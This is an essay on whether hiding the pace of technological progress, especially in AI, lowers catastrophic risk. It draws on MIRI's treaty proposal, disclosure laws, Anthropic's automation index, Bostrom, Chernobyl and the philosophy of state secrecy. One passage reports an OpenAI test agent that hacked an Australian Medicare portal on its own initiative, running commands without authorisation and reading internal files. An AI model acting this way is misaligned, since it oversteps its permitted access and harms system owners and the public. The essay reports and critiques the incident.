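By 2025 MIRI wanted governments to stop other people's research as well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like current techniques. They want to make it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI, and to put anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 under international supervision.

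In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) detailed how a coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could lawfully train another like it from scratch, but people could keep using existing models. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

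The coalition would also have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so breaking the rules at home would be possible but not very practical.

Limits on chips alone would soon fail, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. The two limits are a factor of 100 apart, so at that rate, a model that only just breaks the upper limit today could be trained without anyone's permission in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

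- training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the computation needed for them;
- ways of training AI across scattered chips outside the monitored facilities, or of evading the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would sort this research into controlled work, which scientists could do under supervision, and prohibited work. Governments would have to prevent prohibited work and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases, would stay legal if it didn't advance general capabilities. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons as a precedent, but their proposal goes further by forbidding much of the work itself as well as its publication.

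To enforce this, each country would need an agency that knew the relevant researchers and could punish rule-breakers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors from the United States and China would interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Someone who made a forbidden discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel, much as dath ilan's Szilard went to the Keepers. Whistleblowers could claim asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting violations. A state that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions at first and, if necessary, direct action to disrupt the project.

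Under the inspection rules, governments could demand a surprise inspection and get access within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own spies, as in the 1940s.

Scher and colleagues address many objections to their plan. They admit that no government is ready to sign, and that the plan would sacrifice useful technology and the American lead. In response to the worry that governments would use these powers to oppress people, they argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This assumes that someone could control one, which they think is unlikely on the current path. They also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers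 might work unnoticed on a different approach to AI. A ban might therefore stop the large companies but miss such a group.

The most serious objection may be that the proposal is already out of date. Scher and colleagues focus on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do much AI research. Once they can, inspectors also have to control how people use existing models, which is far more intrusive. A year later, according to Anthropic, its model Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research.

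### Laws that require disclosure

Most new law on advanced AI instead favours publication. Anthropic proposed national disclosure rules in July 2025 for the largest developers, perhaps those with annual revenue above $100 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). These developers would have to publish how they assess and manage major risks. Anthropic argued in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* that the requirements should be light and flexible because safety practices were still at an early stage. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's interests because the company would have to follow the rules.

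California's SB 53, a law along these lines, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on those risks when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish. They also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

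New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws require more disclosure about precautions than about the pace of progress. Neither makes a company publish how much AI is speeding up its research, though a careful reader could learn something about this from the risk reports.

### Anthropic's index

*When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, began Anthropic's voluntary publication of internal data on how far AI was speeding up its own development. It also called for an externally verifiable way to slow or pause frontier AI worldwide, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July.

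In September, Anthropic released a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. The company wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows," according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, and urged other developers to publish the same figures regularly. The measure uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

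Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic got these numbers. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much AI had automated it. Because Claude was rating its own importance, the index would be much more convincing if outside evaluators checked a sample of the ratings by hand.

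Even accurate ratings could exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could raise a large share of them to AL4 within months. The share of tasks Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude had made 26% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). People would still have had to do the rest, and The Next Web reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. METR's later estimate that development was going roughly twice as fast suggests that Claude's help with other tasks also matters, or that the share it led had risen by October.

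Anthropic also published less flattering numbers. In one week in July, only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. A company that only wanted to impress investors would probably have left these figures out.

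### Why a slowdown needs a speedometer

Dath ilan's government can order computing to slow down and hide the reason. Governments on Earth would have to persuade voters, companies and rival states to accept a slowdown, and most of them will want evidence that AI is moving dangerously fast. Scher and colleagues think the political will for their treaty would appear if people understood the risks. If supporters of the treaty also hid the pace of AI, they would be withholding some of the best evidence for it.

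A slowdown also needs rules for when to start and how to judge whether it is working. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says that when AI takes over enough of their research, companies will have to decide on safeguards, and governments will have to decide whether to require more oversight. Benchmarks are a poor guide to either decision because models soon reach the top scores, and the scores don't show how much work a company has handed over to AI. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if developers agree to slow down. If Claude's share of the work kept rising at the same rate after an agreement, the other companies would have good reason to ask why.

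Some of this could happen in private. Inspectors could check a threshold confidentially, as California does with the risks of internal models, and rivals could share figures only with one another. Publication matters most for winning consent, though it may fail to do so. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broad slowdown. Ghaffary reports that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

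### The Medicare portal

Anthropic chose when to publish its index and what to put in it. A case in Australia shows how long the public can wait to learn of an incident that a developer did not plan. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in a test, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and created a small file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records, and officials rated the impact as low.

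Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It told the responsible Australian agency 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day. They confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office found out on 19 September.

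Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained about the delay (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). OpenAI said it had spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given notice sooner, even if it had only partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

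The Australian government was also slow to tell the public. On 18 September its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Announcing a security hole before closing it invites others to exploit it, but the agency had already taken the portal offline on 15 September, so this was a weaker reason to wait.

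The American disclosure laws would probably not have required disclosure of the incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and an agent that reads file names on a foreign server causes none of these. Yet people trying to judge the pace of AI would want to know that an unreleased model had broken into a government website without being asked. In September OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, and promised to disclose incidents that were ready for publication within six business days.

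Australia is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and the government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The effect of a reporting deadline would depend largely on when it starts. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have eliminated almost all of the 29 days OpenAI spent checking its facts, but none of the 54 days before it recorded that anything was wrong.

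## Does public ignorance lower the risk?

A government that managed to hide how fast technology was improving would make its people safer only if their ignorance delayed a disaster by more than it delayed the means of preventing one. The argument that ignorance would do this starts with the possibility that present-day society could not survive certain inventions.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. So far, people have drawn mostly white balls (beneficial inventions) and some grey ones (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls can't be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck.

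Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If the easy method had worked, some people would have used it out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen. He finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city.

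The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody opposes, and no world authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over ten years. Bostrom describes a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes, which are worse.

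### The argument for delay

A supporter of hiding progress could build on this as follows:

1. Some technology that people have not yet invented would, by default, destroy civilisation.
2. The fewer people who look for it, the later somebody will find it.
3. Fewer people will look for it if they do not know how fast technology can improve.
4. A society that meets the technology later will have had more time to prepare.
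5. So hiding the pace of progress makes destruction less likely.

Bostrom gives some support to three of the premises, though the conclusion isn't his. He treats the first as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that there is no black ball. On the second, he answers scientists who say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. He replies that a scientist whose work made no difference to when a discovery happened would be wasting her time and her funders' money. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology adds a significant risk every month until people have defences against it.

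The third premise is shakier, because a funder who knows that computers are getting cheaper may decide to wait.

The history of nuclear weapons shows why the fourth might be true. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. But in 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom imagines that the atmosphere calculation had left a 1% chance of ending all life on Earth, and that ten more years of study would have resolved the uncertainty. A ten-year delay would then have been extremely valuable. He thinks the bomb's makers might have gone ahead anyway, because they feared that Germany would.

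Hiding progress would not reduce the risk from some of the technologies Bostrom calls "black balls". In one of his hypothetical examples, global warming is several times worse than it really is, and many people each do a little damage because they benefit from it. Everyone already uses the technology that causes the harm, and people who had never heard of the problem would keep burning fuel.

Secrecy would also do little once somebody had discovered an easy weapon and word had begun to spread. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from such weapons by perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation would take one attacker or thousands, and if each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of attackers would rarely leave too few. A halving is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10%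 of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six. Keeping the method from half of the would-be attackers would have the same effect. An exception would be a weapon that only a few laboratories could use at first, because closer screening of their staff might delay a catastrophe by several years.

Bostrom doubts that secrecy could last. In his thought experiment where nuclear bombs are easy to make, Szilard can't persuade many physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics instead, physicists who have lost their jobs wonder what the danger is, and some work it out. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", though he admits that if anyone had successfully suppressed a scientific discovery, the public record might not show it. He identifies extremely effective policing and global governance as the general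 remedies, but leaves open whether they would be desirable on balance.

### Yearly risk and years at risk

A stopgap may still be useful if people find a lasting solution in the meantime. Suppose a danger has the same chance *h* of causing a disaster every year, until somebody solves the problem after *T* years, for example by inventing a defence. The chance of a disaster at some point is

$$1-(1-h)^T$$

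As a hypothetical example, suppose an open society runs a 2% risk of disaster each year and takes 25 years to solve the problem. A secretive society runs a 0.5% risk each year but takes 100 years because far fewer people are working on the problem. Both have about a 40% chance of disaster before solving it.

| Policy | Yearly risk | Years until solved | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2% | 25 | 40% |
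| Secrecy, solution takes four times as long | 0.5% | 100 | 39% |
| Secrecy, solution takes twice as long | 0.5% | 50 | 22% |
| Secrecy, solution takes eight times as long | 0.5% | 200 | 63% |

When the yearly risk is small, the total depends almost entirely on *h* multiplied by *T*, which is 0.5 in the first two rows. Secrecy therefore helps only if it cuts the yearly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the wait for a solution. The argument's fourth premise leaves out this condition, because extra years don't mean extra preparation if fewer people are preparing.

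The numbers are only an illustration. Nobody knows the yearly risk of a real technology or how much secrecy would slow the solution, and the risk would probably change from year to year.

Even when the two societies face the same total risk, the timing differs. In the first 25 years, the secretive society has a 12% chance of disaster, compared with 40% for the open one. Bostrom observes that many people would prefer an unavoidable catastrophe to happen after they and their loved ones are dead. Secrecy would appeal to them, but it does almost nothing to preserve humanity's long-term potential.

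Secrecy also works poorly if nobody ever finds a solution, because a risk of 0.5% a year adds up to more than 99% over a thousand years. Bostrom thinks there may never be effective protection against some technologies, possibly including nuclear weapons. A society facing such a technology would have to change how it is governed or give up the technology, and a low yearly risk would only give it more time to do so.

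### When the danger lies in a single step

The formula assumes that each year carries its own risk. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this a *state risk*, because it comes from being in a certain state and grows with the time spent there. For example, the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely it is that a large one will hit. A *step risk* comes from a single transition, such as crossing a minefield, and running across it twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom thought that the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if it happened very quickly. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and perhaps hardly at all on whether the change took 20 milliseconds or 20 hours.

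With a step risk, waiting longer does not add danger each year, so a long delay looks more attractive. But secrecy also can't reduce the yearly risk, because there isn't one. The danger depends on how ready people are when they take the step. Suppose an open society takes it after 25 years, with 1,000 people working on safety throughout, and a secretive society takes it after 100 years, with 100 people. The open society has done 25,000 person-years of safety work and the secretive one only 10,000, despite waiting four times as long. If secrecy had left 500 people working on safety, the secretive society would have done twice as much as the open one. Dath ilan would do better still, since its secret research project adds safety researchers.

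Other risks add up during a delay. If war, pandemics and everything else carry a combined existential risk of 0.1% a year, the risk over 75 extra years is about 7%. If a step would have carried a 20% risk without the delay, the delay improves the odds of survival only if it cuts that risk to below about 14%.

Delay can do harm even if the society survives it. Bostrom uses the term *bleeding world hypothesis* for the idea that the world loses a great deal of value each year it lacks more advanced technology. For instance, better medicine might save people who now die of old age. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive will accept less delay than someone who cares mainly about the distant future.

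### What ignorance costs the defenders

People can build some defences without foreseeing the threat. Bostrom recommends better outbreak monitoring and better air filters to reduce the danger from engineered pathogens, and ordinary diseases already give people a reason to develop both. But hardly anyone would study how to make a superintelligent AI safe without expecting somebody to build one. Public ignorance would therefore do most harm to preparations for entirely new dangers, the ones that hiding progress is supposed to address.

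Bostrom's own principle for research is *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage work on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy is not worth making bombs easier to build. Research funders can follow this principle only if they have a fairly good idea of which technologies are coming and when. Hiding the pace of technological progress from everyone would make it harder for funders to choose which projects to speed up.

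Public ignorance would also remove a source of support for precautions. Bostrom thinks that if bombs were easy to make, a government could probably find the political will to try confiscating the ingredients after explosions had destroyed a few cities. A credible warning might win some of that support earlier. The policing he describes for the worst cases would need much more support. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, computers look for suspicious activity, and officers review what the computers flag. Even well-informed people might refuse this because of the danger of tyranny, and people who believed that technology barely changed would see no reason to consider it.

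Secrecy can also turn gradual progress into a sudden jump. Suppose a hidden laboratory doubles the power of its machines every year for ten years while everybody else's stay the same. If the designs then leak, others can build machines about 1,000 times as powerful as any they have used. In an open society, people would have experienced the doublings one at a time and could have learned from accidents while the machines were still fairly weak. Bostrom suggested in his 2011 paper that information may leak faster as a technological lead grows. If so, a leak is most likely when it would be most disruptive.

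A government that also slows the research, as dath ilan's does with computing, has less hidden capability to release. But if somebody found out how quickly chips could improve, manufacturers might make up for decades of neglected progress in a few years.

Gradual progress is safer only if people learn from the early accidents, and they may not learn much if the authorities conceal what happened.

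### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station pressed the emergency shutdown button on reactor 4. The reactor's power rose sharply and it exploded. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the agency's safety advisers, the shutdown attempt probably contributed to the reactor's destruction.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design. To shut it down, operators lowered rods that absorb neutrons into the core, which should stop the chain reaction. But each rod had a length of graphite hanging below it, with water in the channel below that. When a fully raised rod started to move down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there could speed up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. Under that night's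 conditions, steam bubbles in the cooling water also sped up the reaction, which produced more steam.

Soviet engineers had seen warnings before Chernobyl. In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant, which had the first RBMK reactor, released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but the following year a ministry commission called for work on the emergency shutdown system. A later Soviet inquiry, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, inferred from this that the commission knew the reactor's design was responsible. The inquiry also found that nobody had told those in charge of running RBMK plants the real causes. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post and a much weaker source, says that there were at least 13 serious power-reactor accidents before Chernobyl and that the authorities concealed them even from the industry's managers and operators.

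After the Leningrad accident, the Chernobyl staff did receive a new rule that required operators to shut down an RBMK if the control rods in the core fell below the equivalent of 15 fully inserted ones. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the fatal test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought this rule was about spreading power evenly through the core. Dyatlov had a motive to say this, since he went to prison for his part in the Chernobyl accident, but the Soviet inquiry agreed that the operating instructions treated the rule that way and that nobody had explained that the emergency shutdown itself depended on it. The figure was also hard to check, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

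On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators let the reactivity margin fall below the equivalent of 15 control rods. They might have been more careful if they had known that such a low margin could make the shutdown system dangerous.

A society that screened off its history would have many rules like this one. Its engineers would inherit safety limits that earlier engineers had learned from accidents, without knowing about the accidents. When a limit got in the way, they would have little idea whether they could safely exceed it.

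Secrecy doesn't explain everything that went wrong at Chernobyl, however. The IAEA's advisers blamed poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants for the staff's ignorance of the Leningrad accident, and did not claim that anyone had deliberately hidden it from them. Engineers had found the flaw in the rods in late 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's reactor 4. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and proposed a limit on how many rods operators could raise fully, but nobody introduced it. Many people apparently thought that the dangerous conditions would never arise. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, on the Chornobyl plant's website, also reports that planned improvements came very slowly or not at all. The operators made unapproved changes to the test while running it, which the IAEA's advisers considered reprehensible even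 after learning about the rods.

The silence after the accident was more clearly concealment. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts put almost all the blame on the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. Foreign analysts then had trouble reproducing the power surge with their models, so they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the problem the next year. This delay probably did little harm to safety, since the Soviet authorities had announced changes to the other RBMK reactors within six weeks of the accident. But those changes came quickly because engineers had proposed many of them years before, which makes the earlier failure to tell operators about the danger harder to excuse.

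### Who needs to know

American nuclear weapons programmes had a milder version of the same problem. *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons accidents by the journalist Eric Schlosser, reports that the engineers responsible for making American warheads safe went a long time without full records of accidents involving these weapons. An engineer who doesn't know that warheads have been through fires or fallen from aircraft may underestimate how often they will have to survive such things. No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion in an American warhead, but the missing records made it harder to judge how close the accidents had come.

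A supporter of hiding progress can reply that these secrets were kept from the wrong people. Reactor operators and warhead engineers needed to know about past accidents, and telling them did not require telling the public. A better system would give full information to everyone responsible for safety and withhold it from everyone else. It would also need to ensure that someone acted on the information, since the warning about the rods reached the right plants and still achieved nothing.

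This is a reasonable answer to the Chernobyl case, but someone would have to decide in advance who needs to know. The RBMK's designers gave operators a rule without telling them the main reason for it, and didn't realize how much the omission would matter. A government could reduce such mistakes by informing more people, but every extra insider would make the secret harder to keep.

Even a generous list of people who need to know about a risk would leave out some who could help. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the control rods had contributed to the Chernobyl accident. They had no responsibility for Soviet reactors, and no Soviet official would have thought they needed to know.

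## Who may decide what a society knows

Soviet officials decided who needed to know about the flaw in the RBMK's control rods, and the people who lived near the reactors had no say. If a government hid the pace of technology, someone would have to choose what everyone else may know. They might choose badly, and even if they chose well, it might be wrong for them to have that power.

### Policies that fail once people hear of them

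In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political secrets, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. For example, a large state might hold that it may annex a small neighbour that divides its territory. If it announced this principle, small states would unite against it. Kant took the need for secrecy as a sign that the plan was unjust.

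The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives a counterexample. Police who announced the date of a raid on the local mafia would find nobody there, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. Kant could answer that the principle "police may keep the dates of raids secret" still works once published. But he never said how general a principle should be, and officials can make almost any secret pass by describing it vaguely. A policy described as "we hide how fast computers improve" fails the test, because anyone who read it would guess that computers improve quickly, but the same policy passes if it is described as "we withhold knowledge that could help someone destroy civilisation".

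The legal philosopher David Luban suggested a refinement to the test. If publicity would defeat a policy, that is a sign of injustice only if people would resist the policy at least partly for morally good reasons. A reckless developer who learned the pace of computing and rushed to build an AI would have no such reason, but a citizen who refused to hand over her history books because she distrusted the people collecting them would have a very good one. Hiding the pace would provoke both, so the refined test doesn't settle whether hiding it is unjust.

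The political philosopher John Rawls required principles of justice to be public in a stronger sense. Everyone must know them and know that everyone else does. Citizens must also be able to find out what the rules require of them and roughly how well others comply. This requirement applies to principles, not to every fact, so a government can still have secret codes. But dath ilani citizens put up with extensive surveillance without knowing its purpose.

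The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Rawls was asking too much. He pointed to wartime Britain, where people were expected to "do their bit", though nobody could say exactly how much that was. One reply is that such vagueness matters more as people give up more relative to what they gain, and another is that the British knew there was a war.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the best-known case for free discussion, argues that someone who silences an opinion assumes he cannot be wrong. If the opinion is true, everyone loses a chance to correct a mistake, and if it is false, they lose the better understanding that comes from arguing against it. Officials who hid the pace of computing might be wrong about the danger, and few people outside their group would know enough to correct them. Mill also thought that public scrutiny improves officials even when the public is no wiser than they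 are, because they have to work out before acting how they would defend what they do.

Mill accepted some limits on free speech. He thought a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Publishing instructions for an easily made weapon is close to addressing the mob, but a chart of computing speeds is much more like the newspaper article, because it could only lead to harm through a lot of further work and many other people's decisions.

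### Esoteric morality

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, came close to reversing Kant's test. Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on everyone's happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick argued that some actions are right only if they stay secret. An occasional lie may do good, but if everyone agreed that such lies were acceptable, people would lose their dislike of lying and lie far too often. Universal celibacy would also be disastrous, but society can safely approve of celibacy because most people want to marry anyway.

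Sidgwick went further and said that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric," though he made the doctrine public by publishing this in a book.

The pace of computing doesn't quite match either of Sidgwick's examples. As with celibacy, most people could hear about it without changing what they do, since they have no wish to build an AI. But Sidgwick worried about habits that do harm when they spread, whereas a single AI developer might cause a catastrophe.

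Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He pictured an enlightened few managing a population under rules while keeping the real justification secret. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argued that if consequences determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. They thought this also helps explain why people can accept consequentialism while disapproving of some acts it permits.

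Singer's advice on charity is similar to this idea but milder. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he asks most people for a modest share of their income, though he thinks morality demands much more, because a harsher standard might lead them to give less. Unlike a governor in Williams's picture, he explains this to his readers, so they have a chance to disagree.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer have a good argument that secrecy can be right, at least for people who accept consequentialism, but it doesn't show that any particular group should decide when. Luban observed that leaders aren't wise just because both leaders and the wise are few. Dath ilan's Keepers go through long training for the job, whereas real officials mostly get their positions for reasons other than such training.

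Hiding a moral principle also differs from hiding a fact. Sidgwick's utilitarians keep their real standard of right and wrong from everyone else. A Keeper and an ordinary citizen could both want humanity to survive, and the citizen might agree to stay ignorant for that reason, just as patients in a drug trial agree not to know who is getting the placebo.

### Approving a secret without hearing it

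The political theorist Dennis Thompson gives citizens a role much like that of the patients. As Mokrosinska (2018) describes his view in *Why states have no right to privacy*, officials must admit that they are keeping secrets, give their reasons in general terms, and disclose how they adopt secret policies. Thompson calls this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy." In a version he wrote with Amy Gutmann, citizens also judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. A government that wanted secret prisons would need approval to have them, but wouldn't have to say where they were.

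Mokrosinska thinks governments can have authority without meeting these conditions. The philosopher Christopher Kutz objected that citizens cannot authorise what they do not know about. She replies that citizens authorise the procedure for making decisions and the limits on it, not the content of each decision. Most people are bound by laws they have never read, because a legislature passed those laws properly. A secret order can't guide people who haven't seen it, but it only needs to guide the soldiers or spies who carry it out. She agrees with Thompson that accountability is a serious problem, since citizens who grant a power must be able to take it back.

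Dath ilan's closed assembly fits Mokrosinska's account better than Thompson's because it followed a recognised procedure. The public knows that history is hidden, as Thompson requires, but doesn't know why.

In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar finds a practical weakness in Thompson's conditions. Giving reasons for a secret can reveal part of it. Only the government can judge how much, so it can always claim that a fuller explanation would be dangerous. For decades, American officials refused to publish even the total budget of their intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told Congress that a single figure would start a debate about what it included and soon lead to the details. Since 2007 the government has published the total every year while keeping most of the details secret. Colby's fear was probably exaggerated, but nobody outside the government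 could show that while the total was secret.

The pace of computing is a much harder case than a budget. If citizens voted publicly on whether to hide how fast computers could improve, the vote would satisfy Thompson, but every ambitious engineer would learn from it that computers could improve quickly. His approach works when a secret can be described in general terms without harm, as missile codes can, but a general description of the pace of progress reveals much of what the government wants to hide.

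### When the secret is history

Citizens who let their government hide missile codes still know what governments have done with such powers before. If the government hides history itself, they lose that record. They can't read about officials who abused secrecy, check what earlier officials promised to release, or even confirm that the assembly voted. The review that Gutmann and Thompson wanted never takes place, because the secret is meant to outlast everyone who approved it.

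The first generation could at least consent, since it knew what it was giving up, but later generations could not. Most laws also bind people who never consented to them, but people can normally read the laws they inherit and repeal them. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* finds in Thompson's essay an implicit appeal to hypothetical consent, the idea that citizens might agree to a secret policy if they had the opportunity. A Keeper could say the same of people not yet born, and she might be right, since most people would rather live without history than die. But the people claiming this consent are also keeping the secret, and they can't check whether anyone would agree without telling somebody.

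In each generation, the Keepers could choose a dozen citizens by lot, show them the evidence and let them vote on whether to continue the secrecy. By Grimes's most optimistic estimate of how often people leak, a panel of 12 would add little risk. The panel would still depend on the Keepers for its evidence, unless its members could search the hidden archives themselves.

Giving the public a false reason damages Thompson's position more than giving no reason. In Brennan's "dark ilan", the pace of computing is a cover for a stranger secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar case, in which the real purpose of the courts is to keep the peace, but people accept verdicts more readily if they believe the purpose is justice. A rule telling judges to encourage this belief would fail if the public heard of it. A more general rule, that officials may disguise one legitimate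 aim as another, could still work if it were published. But people who had approved that rule would no longer know what they were approving when officials asked for anything else. Their consent would show that they trusted the officials, but not that they agreed with the policy.

### What secrecy does for those who keep it

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had first-hand experience of secret research, because his laboratory had worked on how missile warheads could survive re-entry. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), he argued that access to secrets gives people status and power, and that secrecy shelters corruption. Insiders therefore have reasons to keep secrets that no longer protect anyone. He thought openness was a democracy's great advantage over a dictatorship, because critics can find mistakes that insiders would rather hide.

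Secrecy can grow without corruption. An official with a borderline document may lose her job if she releases something harmful, but will rarely suffer for withholding something harmless. In the late 1990s the American government was creating more than 3.5 million new secrets a year. Sagar points out that this number alone doesn't prove excess, because outsiders can't tell how many of the secrets are necessary.

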